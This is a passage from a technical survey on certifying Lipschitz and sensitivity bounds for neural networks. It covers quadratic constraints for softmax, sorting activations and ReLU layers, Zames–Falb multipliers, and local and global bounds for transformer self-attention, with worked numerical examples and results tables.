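$$\sum_i t_i\,\Delta\sigma_i\,(\Delta s_i-2\Delta\sigma_i)\;\ge\;0 .$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every final logit leaves $\Delta\sigma$ unchanged and adds $c\sum_i t_i\Delta\sigma_i$ to the left-hand side. The output changes sum to zero, so this term vanishes if all $t_i$ are equal. If two of them differ, shifting output between those two coordinates makes the sum $\sum_i t_i\Delta\sigma_i$ nonzero, and a large $c$ of the right sign then makes the whole expression negative. One softmax therefore has a single free weight, whereas $n$ separate activations have $n$. In the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues also describe softmax with one constraint multiplied by one number $\lambda\ge0$, but they use the looser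 slope limit of 1 instead of 1/2.

A small calculation shows what the missing weights cost. Let only the first logit move, by $d$, and let $h$ be the change in the outputs. The slope of an output in its own logit is at most 1/4, so $|h_1|$ is at most $|d|/4$. Co-coercivity gives $h_1d\ge2\|h\|^2\ge2h_1^2$, and so only $|h_1|\le|d|/2$. Using the fact that the output changes sum to zero closes part of the gap. The other $n-1$ changes must then sum to $-h_1$, which makes $\|h\|^2$ at least $h_1^2\,n/(n-1)$ and gives

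$$|h_1|\;\le\;\frac{n-1}{2n}\,|d| .$$

This is exactly 1/4 for two logits, but for 1,000 logits it is 0.4995, nearly twice the true value. Sigmoids that each act on their own coordinate have slopes between 0 and 1/4, so giving each one its own weight would make the bound exact in a layer of any width.

### Sorting activations

The condition that the output changes sum to zero is an equality, so its weight in the S-procedure can have either sign. Pauli and colleagues used equalities of this kind to extend LipSDP to other functions that mix their coordinates, including GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's inputs into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is also called MaxMin and returns the larger number followed by the smaller. Designers of networks with a small Lipschitz constant like these activations because rearranging numbers preserves the size of a gradient.

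Coordinate-by-coordinate constraints fail here too. MaxMin turns $(0,5)$ into $(5,0)$ and $(0,6)$ into $(6,0)$, so a change in the second input appears in the first output. But sorting never increases the distance between two inputs, and it preserves the sum of each group. Let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta\phi$ be the input and output changes of one group, and let $a$ and $b$ be the sums of their coordinates. The constraint that Pauli and colleagues derived is then

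$$\lambda\big(\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta\phi\|^2\big)+\gamma(a^2-b^2)-2\tau a(a-b)+2\nu b(a-b)\;\ge\;0$$

for any $\lambda\ge0$ and any real $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\nu$. The last three terms are zero for the real activation, because $a=b$. They still help, since the S-procedure also tests changes with $a\ne b$, which sorting never produces. Setting $\tau=\nu=0$ left the bounds unchanged in their tests. That leaves two weights per group, which for MaxMin is one per neuron, as many as LipSDP has.

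The Householder activation has a learned unit vector $v$. It leaves an input $x$ unchanged if $v^{\top}x>0$ and otherwise reflects it to $x-2v(v^{\top}x)$. Neither case changes the component of $x$ perpendicular to $v$, so the same constraint holds when the perpendicular component of each change replaces the sum of its coordinates.

MaxMin can also be written with ReLUs, as $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, so ordinary LipSDP applies. LipSDP certifies a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt2$ for MaxMin, although the true constant is 1. The bound is loose because the separate slope restrictions allow both ReLUs to stay constant at once, so that both outputs follow $x_2$, which never happens in MaxMin.

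Pauli and colleagues trained MaxMin networks to classify handwritten digits and compared the methods on them. The lower bound in the table is the largest gradient norm over 200,000 random inputs.

| Layers, units per layer | Sampled lower bound | Group constraints | MaxMin written as ReLUs | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 2, 64 | 63.35 | 73.77 | 74.31 | 83.98 |
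| 5, 32 | 106.35 | 224.53 | 388.0 | 298.41 |
| 8, 32 | 113.34 | 401.03 | 1,078.5 | 780 |
| 18, 32 | 267.32 | 17,432 | – | 73,405 |

The group constraints give the best certificate in every row. For the smallest network, an exhaustive search over sorting patterns gives an upper bound of 22.02, and the certificate is within 3% of it. Writing MaxMin as ReLUs gives a worse bound than multiplying norms in three of the four networks where both figures exist. At 18 layers, the certificate is 65 times the sampled lower bound, and the true constant could be anywhere in between. The group constraints improve on the product of norms by much more when perturbations are measured by the largest change in any one pixel. For the 8-layer network, the bound on one class score is about 4,300, compared with 20 million from the product of norms.

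### All constraints of a ReLU layer

Pauli and colleagues started from two known properties of sorting. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found every quadratic constraint of a ReLU layer by going through the sign patterns of its input. Fix a pattern and put its signs on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. The input is then $D|v|$ and the output is $\tfrac12(I+D)|v|$, where $|v|$ can be any vector of nonnegative numbers. For this pattern, the constraint with multiplier $M$ says that

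$$|v|^{\top}M_D|v|\ge0,\qquad M_D=\begin{bmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}^{\top}M\begin{bmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}.$$

A matrix is copositive if its quadratic form is nonnegative on all nonnegative vectors. A layer of $n$ ReLUs has $2^n$ sign patterns, so $M$ must pass $2^n$ copositivity tests. An incremental constraint needs $4^n$ tests because it involves two inputs, each with its own pattern. Even one test is computationally hard, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues used a stricter condition that fits into a semidefinite program, requiring $M_D$ to be the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a matrix with no negative entries.

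On a network with three ReLUs, ordinary LipSDP gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528, and the full set of incremental constraints gave 1.1817. The largest ratio of output change to input change among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is exact to the digits shown. Diagonal weights are therefore not the best possible, even for ReLU. In a feedback loop with four ReLUs, the full set proved stability for loop gains up to about 1.10, compared with 0.70 for a combination of older constraints. But the full set would need over a million incremental tests for only ten ReLUs.

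The Householder activation also mixes its coordinates, but it is much easier to handle. It is linear on each side of a plane, and a quadratic form has the same value at a vector and at its negative, so each linear piece must satisfy its inequality on the whole space. For a single group, Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtained a complete set of ordinary constraints from two eigenvalue conditions, without a copositivity test.

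If $M_{22}$ has no positive eigenvalues, an incremental constraint holds for softmax exactly when $M_{11}+M_{12}J+JM_{12}^{\top}+JM_{22}J$ has no negative eigenvalues for any softmax Jacobian $J$. The condition is necessary because the Jacobian approximates how the output changes for small changes in the input. It is sufficient because the expression is concave in $J$, so the condition also holds for the average Jacobian between two inputs, which maps their difference to the difference in outputs. Because softmax is not piecewise linear, there is one matrix condition for every possible set of attention weights, and a program would need a further argument to reduce them to a finite number.

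### Multipliers from a convex potential

Softmax, ReLU and RMSNorm (before its learned scaling) are all gradients of convex functions. This property yields constraints that relate several evaluations of the same function, even when the function mixes its coordinates.

Let $f$ be convex, and let its gradient have Lipschitz constant $\ell$. Write $f_i$ and $g_i$ for its value and gradient at a point $x_i$. Any two points satisfy

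$$f_i\;\ge\;f_j+g_j^{\top}(x_i-x_j)+\frac1{2\ell}\|g_i-g_j\|^2 .$$

To see why, subtract the linear function $g_j^{\top}x$ from $f$. The resulting function has its minimum at $x_j$. A gradient step of length $1/\ell$ from $x_i$ lowers this function by at least $\|g_i-g_j\|^2/(2\ell)$, and cannot take it below its minimum. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2015), in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods*, showed that conditions of this kind are also sufficient, meaning that if a finite list of points, values and gradients satisfies them for every pair, some smooth convex function fits the whole list. A certificate therefore cannot get a stronger inequality from smoothness and convexity alone. It would also have to use facts specific to softmax, such as its constant output sum.

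For softmax at temperature 1, $f$ is log-sum-exp and $\ell=1/2$, so the factor $1/(2\ell)$ is 1. Take $m$ rows of logits $s_1,\dots,s_m$ with outputs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$, and compare each row $j$ with row $\pi(j)$, where $\pi$ is any permutation. When the $m$ inequalities are added, the values of log-sum-exp cancel, leaving

$$\sum_j\sigma_j^{\top}\big(s_j-s_{\pi(j)}\big)\;\ge\;\sum_j\|\sigma_j-\sigma_{\pi(j)}\|^2 .$$

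With two rows, this is co-coercivity again. Without the right-hand side, it is cyclic monotonicity, which Rockafellar proved characterizes the gradients of convex functions, including their generalized gradients at kinks.

Weighted sums of these inequalities give a matrix of weights. Let $p_i$ be $\sigma_i$ minus the uniform output $1/n$ in each coordinate, so that $p_i=0$ when all logits are zero. Then

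$$\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\;p_i^{\top}(s_j-2p_j)\;\ge\;0$$

for every doubly hyperdominant matrix $T$, which means that its off-diagonal entries are at most zero and its rows and columns have nonnegative sums. When these sums are zero, $T$ is a nonnegative combination of matrices of the form identity minus permutation, and the inequality follows from the previous one. If some sums are positive, adding a row of zero logits to the list reduces the problem to the same case.

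With a diagonal $T$, the constraints do not relate the rows to each other, so they allow two rows with identical logits to have different outputs. Off-diagonal entries rule this out, but they can be used only when the rows are copies of the same function, with the same temperature and number of logits. In a model that generates text, token $i$ has only $i$ logits, so different rows of one head are different functions.

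The rows can also be the same softmax at different times, which leads to Zames–Falb multipliers. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives them for a scalar monotone function in a few lines, and the argument works equally well with vectors. Convexity bounds $p_t^{\top}(s_t-s_{t-k})$ from below by the change in the potential between times $t-k$ and $t$. For signals of finite energy these changes sum to zero over all $t$, so

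$$\sum_t p_t^{\top}s_t\;\ge\;\sum_t p_t^{\top}s_{t-k}\qquad\text{for every delay }k .$$

A Zames–Falb multiplier combines these inequalities with different weights on different delays. In *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers*, Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018) require the weight at delay zero to be positive and greater than the sum of the absolute values of the other weights, which must be zero or negative unless the function is odd. Softmax with two logits is odd after subtracting 1/2, but softmax with three logits is not odd after subtracting 1/3, because an output can rise from 1/3 by up to 2/3 but fall by at most 1/3. Carrasco and colleagues also note that, in discrete time, no wider class of multipliers preserves positivity for every monotone function. Still, *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails* (2026) concerns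 stable loops that a test with these multipliers cannot certify.

Safonov and Kulkarni, and later Mancera and Safonov, extended the multipliers to functions with many inputs and outputs and to repeated copies of such functions. *DREAM* (2026) uses Zames–Falb constraints on the gradient of a smooth, strongly convex function to analyse a momentum algorithm as a feedback loop, and *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022) uses them for ReLU layers. No paper seems to have applied them to softmax yet. The constraints above follow from the general theory, but without experiments it is unclear how much they would improve a certificate for attention.

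### Coupled weights fail for differences

A Lipschitz bound requires constraints that hold for the difference between two runs of a network, and those from doubly hyperdominant multipliers generally do not. For example, the original LipSDP paper used invalid coupled weights built from terms $(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^{\top}$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. These matrices are doubly hyperdominant, so they are valid for the outputs of one run of a ReLU layer, but not for the difference between two runs.

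Pauli, Koch and colleagues found the error while developing a training method based on LipSDP, and reported it in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). One of their counterexamples has the same form as the two-neuron example, with tanh neurons and biases that make the network approximate a cosine. The other shows that coupling can also fail when the input changes differ. Two ReLUs with inputs $(0,1)$ in one run and $(-1.5,0)$ in the other have input changes of 1.5 and 1 and output changes of 0 and 1. The coupled expression should be nonnegative, but it equals $2(0-1)\big[(1.5-1)-(0-1)\big]=-3$. (The paper gives $-2$, which does not affect the argument.) Later work such as *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states LipSDP with diagonal weights only. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that their coupled version almost coincided with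 a lower bound on the true constant, but this is not evidence that a valid certificate would be as tight.

Coupling softmax rows fails, as coupling neurons does, because copies that start at different points respond differently to the same change. For example, adding $(1,0)$ to rows with logits $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$ raises their first outputs by 0.231 and 0.011, respectively. Because the input changes are equal, the coupled expression reduces to $-2\|\Delta\sigma_1-\Delta\sigma_2\|^2$, which is about $-0.19$. Kulkarni and Safonov called the corresponding limitation for multipliers with memory "incremental positivity nonpreservation".

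Coupling over time remains valid when every change is measured from a steady state of the feedback loop. If the steady-state logits are $s^\star$, the map from $\delta$ to $\sigma(s^\star+\delta)-\sigma(s^\star)$ is the same at all times, is zero at $\delta=0$ and is still the gradient of a convex function. Zames–Falb multipliers can therefore help to prove convergence to a known steady state. They cannot be used in the same way to prove that any two trajectories approach each other, and rows with different steady-state logits still cannot share off-diagonal weights.

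Some coupled constraints do hold for differences. For two neurons with slopes between 0 and 1, input changes $\Delta v_i$ and output changes $\Delta w_i$, Vahedi Noori and colleagues proved that

$$(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)^2+2\,\Delta w_1\Delta w_2\;\ge\;0 .$$

If the two inputs move in the same direction, so do the outputs. If they move in opposite directions, the product of the output changes is no larger in magnitude than the product of the input changes, and the square outweighs it. This constraint did not improve the bound for the three-ReLU network, so the improvement there came from other members of the complete set.

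The constraint can fail for two softmax rows when an inner product replaces the product. Suppose the logits of three tokens change by $(0,1,2)$ in both rows. Initially, one row splits almost all its attention weight equally between tokens 1 and 2, and the other between tokens 2 and 3. Token 2's weight then rises by 0.231 in the first row and falls by 0.231 in the second, so the inner product of the output changes is about $-0.053$, although the difference between the input changes is zero.

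## Dot-product attention

Attention over a fixed memory has a finite Lipschitz constant because only the query changes. In a transformer, the same tokens supply the queries, keys and values, so changing one token can alter both the attention weights and the vectors being averaged. Attention then still has a finite gain but no finite Lipschitz constant.

The tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the rows of a matrix $X$. For one head, the attention logits form the matrix $XAX^{\top}$, where $A=W_Q^{\top}W_K/\sqrt{d_K}$. Softmax turns each row of logits into a row of the attention map $P(X)$, and the head returns $F(X)=P(X)XW_V^{\top}$. We use $\|\cdot\|$ to denote the largest singular value of a matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F$ to denote the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

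### A finite gain

Each output $o_i$ is an average of the values $v_j=W_Vx_j$, so it is never longer than the longest value. The squared length of an average is also at most the average of the squared lengths, which gives

$$\|o_i\|^2\;\le\;\sum_j a_{ij}\|v_j\|^2\;\le\;\sum_j\|v_j\|^2 .$$

This is a quadratic constraint for each output token, and an optimizer can give each token its own weight. Adding the $n$ constraints gives

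$$\|F(X)\|_F\;\le\;\sqrt n\,\|W_V\|\,\|X\|_F .$$

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same factor by showing that $\|P\|\le\sqrt n$. This bound holds for any attention weights, so it does not involve $W_Q$ or $W_K$.

The factor $\sqrt n$ arises because many tokens can copy a single large one. Suppose the tokens are scalars, the logits are $x_ix_j$, and the values equal the tokens. One token is a large number $R$ and the other $n-1$ are $1/\sqrt R$. Each small token has logit $\sqrt R$ for the large token and $1/R$ for the small ones, so for large $R$ every token puts nearly all its weight on $R$. The output is then $n$ numbers close to $R$, while the input has only one, so the ratio of their norms approaches $\sqrt n$.

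### No finite Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Their proof is easiest to follow with scalar tokens, logits $ax_ix_j$ and outputs $f_i=\sum_jP_{ij}x_j$. Moving $x_i$ changes the query of token $i$, and it also changes the token's own key and value. The derivative is

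$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\sum_jP_{ij}(x_j-f_i)^2+a\,x_iP_{ii}(x_i-f_i)+P_{ii}.$$

The sum in the first term is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights of token $i$. If $x_i=0$, all logits of this token are zero, so its attention weights are uniform regardless of the other tokens. The middle term vanishes, and the derivative becomes $a$ times the ordinary variance of the tokens, plus $1/n$. Spreading the other tokens further apart makes this variance arbitrarily large, so no finite constant bounds the derivative for all inputs.

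With the three tokens $0$, $R$ and $-R$, the variance is $2R^2/3$ and the derivative is

$$\frac{2aR^2}{3}+\frac13 ,$$

which is 67 for $R=10$ and $a=1$. Moving the middle token from 0 to 0.1 raises its output from 0 to 5.76 and leaves the other two outputs almost unchanged, so the output change is about 58 times the input change. The gain is unremarkable at the same input. The tokens $0.1$, $10$ and $-10$ have norm 14.1 and their outputs have norm 15.3, a ratio of 1.08, well below the limit of $\sqrt3$. The output of the middle token can never leave the interval from $-10$ to $10$, but it crosses most of that interval while its input moves by a few tenths.

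Kim and colleagues extend the proof to vector tokens, to several heads with nonzero weight matrices, and to every norm $\ell_p$ with $p\ge1$. They show that the result still holds when the queries and keys have biases. It also holds with a mask that stops each token from attending to later ones, because the zero token can be the last in the sequence.

The result rules out every incremental quadratic constraint that would imply a finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose that such a constraint held for all inputs, with a multiplier whose block $M_{22}$ has only negative eigenvalues, all at most $-m$. If $\rho$ is the ratio of output change to input change, the constraint would give

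$$m\rho^2\;\le\;\|M_{11}\|+2\|M_{12}\|\rho ,$$

and $\rho$ could not exceed a fixed number. Combining constraints does not help, because a nonnegative combination of valid constraints is itself a valid constraint. A semidefinite program that seeks a global Lipschitz bound for attention will therefore find no solution, whichever valid multipliers it uses. A constraint on the direction of the change fails too. With $a=-1$, the derivative in the example is $-66.3$, so co-coercivity does not carry over from softmax to attention.

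Kim and colleagues concluded that standard attention is unsuitable where a network must have a known Lipschitz constant, and proposed a variant based on distances between queries and keys. They also noted that standard attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, because its derivative is continuous. Later work has estimated that constant.

### Sensitivity around a known input

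*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo et al., 2024) studies how far the output can move from its value at a given input $X$ when $X$ is replaced by some $X'$ with $\|X'-X\|_F\le\epsilon$. Finding the exact maximum is a nonconvex problem, so the paper derives an upper bound, called LoFAST.

Let head $l$ have the logit matrix $A_l$, and let $B_l$ be the product of its value matrix and its part of $W_O$, transposed to act on rows. The layer is $F(X)=HX+\sum_lP_l(X)XB_l$, where $H$ is the identity if there is a residual connection and zero otherwise. The output change splits into two parts:

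$$\Big[H(X'-X)+\sum_lP_l(X)(X'-X)B_l\Big]+\sum_l\big(P_l(X')-P_l(X)\big)X'B_l .$$

The attention maps in the bracket are fixed at their values at $X$, so the bracketed expression is linear in the perturbation. The matrix of this linear map is $H\otimes I+\sum_lP_l(X)\otimes B_l^{\top}$, where $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product. The expression's largest possible size is exactly $\zeta(X)\epsilon$, where $\zeta(X)$ is the largest singular value of this matrix. Because the matrix combines the residual connection and all heads, their contributions can partly cancel.

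The other part contains the change in the attention weights. With $\Gamma=X'-X$, the logits of a head change by

$$\Gamma A_lX^{\top}+XA_l\Gamma^{\top}+\Gamma A_l\Gamma^{\top}.$$

Havens and colleagues bound the size of each term, use the Lipschitz constant 1 for softmax, and multiply by the largest possible norm of $X'B_l$. Their faster version of the final bound is

$$\zeta(X)\epsilon+\sum_l\epsilon\big(\|A_lX^{\top}\|+\|XA_l\|+\epsilon\|A_l\|\big)\big(\|XB_l\|+\epsilon\|B_l\|\big).$$

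Using the sharp softmax constant of 1/2 would halve the sum over heads. The input $X$ appears in both factors of each term, through the logits and through the values, so doubling $X$ roughly quadruples the sum for small $\epsilon$. Havens and colleagues take this as a theoretical reason for normalizing the input to attention.

The bound can be very accurate when the input is small. For one attention layer with its residual connection, Havens and colleagues compared the bound with the largest change found by gradient search, which is a lower bound on the true maximum. They also computed a bound from SpecFormer, a method by Hu and colleagues that uses a Lipschitz constant for the whole ball around $X$.

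| Perturbation size $\epsilon$ | Largest change found | LoFAST | SpecFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0286 | 0.0291 | 16.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.1427 | 0.1462 | 90.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.2860 | 0.2943 | 197.0 |

LoFAST is within 3% of the lower bound in each row. Part of its advantage over SpecFormer is that it compares each point in the ball only with the centre $X$, while a Lipschitz constant on the ball must cover every pair of points. Comparing with the centre is enough to certify a classifier's prediction at $X$. If the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt2$ times the bound on the output change, no perturbation within the ball can change the prediction.

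To apply the bound to whole networks, Havens and colleagues changed the architecture. They trained vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image, and replaced layer normalization with a projection that shortens long vectors and leaves short ones unchanged. A second projection limited the input of each attention head to norm at most 1. They also limited the norms of the weight matrices and made the feedforward layers 1-Lipschitz. Because of these changes, the results don't apply to a standard transformer, although they do apply to standard attention.

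LoFAST was compared with α,β-CROWN, a general verifier that propagates bounds through a network. The comparison used 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that no perturbation of the given size changes the predicted class.

| Network | Method | $\epsilon=0.02$ | $\epsilon=0.05$ | $\epsilon=0.1$ | Seconds per image |
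|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | α,β-CROWN | 41.2% | 14.1% | failed | 6.7 |
| 3 layers | LoFAST | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 0.055 |
| 5 layers | α,β-CROWN | 44.7% | failed | failed | 20.4 |
| 5 layers | LoFAST | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.094 |

LoFAST is more than 100 times faster but certifies fewer images at the smallest perturbation. The general verifier ran out of memory at six layers. The two methods also certify different images. In a separate test on a three-layer network at $\epsilon=0.05$, running LoFAST first and the verifier on the remaining images certified 20.0% of images, compared with 14.4% for the verifier alone, and took less time.

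Havens and colleagues repeated the certification for a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, where the perturbation is a small shift in the vectors that represent the words. Replacing a word usually shifts its vector much further, so these certificates guarantee little about changes to the text itself.

### Using the attention map

LoFAST assumes that softmax may be at its most sensitive, even when the attention weights at $X$ are known and show otherwise. Yudin and colleagues use those weights. For one head, they bound the norm of the Jacobian at $X$ by

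$$\|J_F(X)\|\;\le\;\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\|M_i\|\Big),\qquad M_i=\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^{\top},$$

where $p_i$ is row $i$ of the attention map and $M_i$ is the softmax Jacobian for that row. The term with $\|P\|$ comes from changes in the values under fixed attention weights. The factor 2 is there because each token acts on the logits as a query and as a key, and both effects have the same bound. Biases fit into the formula if one appends the constant 1 to every token.

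Yudin and colleagues also found a simple bound on $\|M_i\|$. If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in the row, then

$$\|M_i\|\;\le\;g_1=p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big)\;\le\;\tfrac12 .$$

The proof uses an eigenvector $y$ for the largest eigenvalue $\alpha$ of $M_i$. Its entries sum to zero and satisfy $(p_j-\alpha)y_j=p_jc$, where $c=\sum_lp_ly_l$. Since $\alpha$ lies between the two largest weights, the entry $y_{(1)}$ has the opposite sign to all the others, apart from ties. We can take $y_{(1)}$ to be positive. The other entries then sum to $-y_{(1)}$, and each has a weight of at most $p_{(2)}$, so $c\ge(p_{(1)}-p_{(2)})y_{(1)}$. Substituting this into the equation for the largest weight gives the bound. This bound is never larger than the row-sum bound $2p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$. When the two largest weights are 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.24, compared with 0.42 for the row-sum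 bound.

The value of $g_1$ is small when one token has nearly all the weight or when attention is close to uniform over many tokens. Yudin and colleagues infer that attention is less sensitive in both cases. For uniform attention, this holds only if $\|X\|$ stays fixed as the context grows. With one token at zero and the rest split equally between $R$ and $-R$, the zero token has $\|M_i\|=1/n$, but $\|X\|^2=(n-1)R^2$. The product $\|M_i\|\|X\|^2$ stays close to $R^2$ for any context length, and so does the derivative in Kim and colleagues' proof when $a=1$.

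The bound on $\|M_i\|$ takes little compute to evaluate and differentiate, so Yudin and colleagues turned it into a training penalty called JaSMin. One version takes the largest or average value of $\log g_1$ over the rows of each attention map, then sums these values over all heads and layers. Another penalizes the ratio of $g_1$ to the same expression for the $k$-th largest weight, which encourages each row to spread its weight evenly over at least $k$ tokens.

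They fine-tuned a vision transformer with and without the penalty and attacked it with small changes to the pixels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the penalty with $k=10$ raised accuracy under a gradient attack of size 4/255 from 12.9% to 19.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.9% to 89.1%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, it raised accuracy at size 2/255 from 2.1% to 3.7%. No setting they tried on either CIFAR dataset exceeded about 5% accuracy under AutoAttack. These results cover only the attacks tested, and the penalty does not provide a robustness certificate.

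### Why a bound at one point does not certify a region

The formula of Yudin and colleagues bounds the derivative at $X$. By continuity, nearly the same bound holds in some neighbourhood of $X$, but the formula does not give the neighbourhood's radius. Luo and colleagues reproduce the formula in their survey as a Lipschitz constant without naming a region, and the formula is false under that reading.

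With $a=1$ and the tokens $1$, $10$ and $-10$, the token at 1 puts 99.99% of its weight on the token at 10, so its softmax is nearly saturated. The other two tokens attend almost entirely to themselves. The norm of $P$ is about 1.41 and the term with the softmax Jacobian adds 0.10, so the bound is 1.51. Moving the first token from 1 to 0 changes the input by 1, but that token's output falls from 10.0 to 0, nearly seven times the change that a Lipschitz constant of 1.51 would allow. The derivative reaches 67 on the way.

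A Lipschitz constant for a ball has to bound the derivative at every point in it. The simplest repair replaces quantities known only at $X$ by their worst cases. Within distance $r$ of $X$, the norm of the input is at most $\|X\|+r$, every $\|M_i\|$ is at most 1/2, and $\|P\|$ is at most $\sqrt n$. The constant on the ball is therefore at most

$$\|W_V\|\big(\sqrt n+(\|X\|+r)^2\|A\|\big).$$

For the three tokens and $r=1$, this gives 232.

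A smaller ball allows a much better bound, because the attention weights cannot change much inside it. For $r=0.1$, the first token stays above 0.9 and the second above 9.9, so their logit is at least 8.91. The first token's logit with itself is at most 1.21, and its logit with the third is at most $-8.91$. The first token therefore puts at least 99.95% of its attention weight on the second token throughout the ball, and the other two rows are even more concentrated. Substituting these limits into the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of 2.1 for every pair of inputs in the ball. No such argument can give a bound this small for $r=1$, because that ball contains the input where the derivative is 67.

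LoFAST remains valid at $r=1$ because it uses the attention map at $X$ only in the term where that map is held fixed. In this example, it limits the output change to 447. The gain bound limits the change to 51, because the outputs at $X$ and $X'$ have norms of at most $\sqrt3\,\|X\|_F$ and $\sqrt3\,(\|X\|_F+1)$. For large perturbations, a bound based on the fact that outputs are averages can be tighter than a bound on their rate of change.

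### Bounds on a set of inputs

Emadi bounds attention on the set of all inputs whose tokens have length at most $b$. The size of a perturbation is its largest effect on any one token, so averaging cannot enlarge it and the factor $\sqrt n$ disappears. For temperature $\tau$, the Lipschitz constant on this set is at most

$$\|W_O\|\sum_{h}\Big(\|W_V^{h}\|+\frac{2b^2}{\tau\sqrt{d_K}}\,\|W_Q^{h}\|\,\|W_K^{h}\|\,\|W_V^{h}\|\Big).$$

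The two terms bound the two ways the input affects the output, through the values and through the attention weights. If every token moves by at most $\delta$, the values move by at most $\|W_V\|\delta$, and so does any average of them with fixed weights. The queries and keys also move, which changes each logit at a rate of at most $2b\|W_Q\|\|W_K\|\delta/\sqrt{d_K}$. The sum of absolute changes in a row of attention weights is at most $1/\tau$ times the largest logit change. Multiplying this bound by the largest possible norm of a value, $\|W_V\|b$, gives the weight term.

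At one known input, Emadi multiplies the weight term by the largest $\theta$ of any row in the head, where $\theta$ is the exact softmax sensitivity described earlier. On the set, the bound must use 1 in place of $\theta$, because the attention weights between two inputs are unknown. This probably loosens the bound only slightly in practice. The two bounds nearly agree if even one row in the head has $\theta$ close to 1, and such rows were common in every layer that Emadi sampled.

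Only the weight term grows with $b$, and it grows quadratically. A normalization layer with unit scale outputs tokens of length about $\sqrt d$, so the factor $2b^2/\sqrt{d_K}$ becomes $2d/\sqrt{d_K}$. For $d=1{,}024$ and $d_K=64$, this factor is 256, which is then multiplied by the norms of the weight matrices. The bound does not grow with context length, but it still assumes that every query, key and value has the greatest possible length and the least favourable direction.

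The scalar tokens $0$, $10$ and $-10$ with $a=1$ allow a direct comparison of the bounds. The Jacobian at these tokens has norm 67.0. Emadi's bounds measure changes in the input and output by the largest change in any one token, and in that norm the value is 67.7. The table also includes two older bounds, one by Hu and colleagues and one by Castin and colleagues, both as quoted by Luo and colleagues, and a bound for a whole set from the appendix of Yudin and colleagues' paper.

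| Bound | What it needs to know | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudin and colleagues, with attention map | $X$ and $P(X)$ | infinitesimal changes at $X$ | 134 |
| Emadi, with $\theta$ | longest token, $\theta$ of each row | infinitesimal changes at $X$ | 179 |
| Havens and colleagues | $X$, $P(X)$ and a radius | changes from $X$ within the radius | 401 for small radii |
| Hu and colleagues | $\|X\|_F$ and a radius | any two inputs in the ball | 4,800 for small radii |
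| Emadi, on a set | limit on token length | any two inputs in the set | 201 |
| Yudin and colleagues, on a set | limit on token length, $n$ | any two inputs in the set | 348 |
| Castin and colleagues | limit on token length, $n$ | any two inputs in the set | 624 |

Havens and colleagues' figure is three times Yudin and colleagues' because it uses 1 for the sensitivity of softmax, but the actual value at this input is 1/3. LoFAST was within 3% of the lower bound in the earlier test, where the weight term was negligible, but here that term makes up almost the whole bound. Two of the set bounds grow with $\sqrt n$ because they use the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence.

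For long contexts, Emadi's bound of 201 for the set is at most about twice the true constant. If the nonzero tokens are split equally between $10$ and $-10$, the derivative at the zero token approaches 100 as the context grows, and the norm of the Jacobian approaches 101. The lower figure of 67.7 is for a single input with three tokens, so it doesn't show how loose the bound is for the whole set.

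## Query-key products and gated units

An attention logit is a sum of products in which both factors depend on the input, and a gated feedforward layer multiplies two functions of the same token. Quadratic constraints work less well for these products than for any other operation in a transformer block. Softmax and the usual activations satisfy useful constraints for all inputs, but a product does so only when its factors stay within known ranges.

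### No global constraint for a product

Let $z=xy$, and suppose that the constraint

$$q(x,y,z)=Q(x,y)+2z(b_1x+b_2y)+cz^2\;\ge\;0$$

holds for all $x$ and $y$, where $Q$ is a quadratic form. The constraint can limit the size of $z$ only if $c$ is negative. Now multiply $x$ and $y$ by $t$, which multiplies $z$ by $t^2$. The first term grows as $t^2$, the second as $t^3$ and the last as $t^4$. For large $t$ the last term decides the sign, so $c$ cannot be negative.

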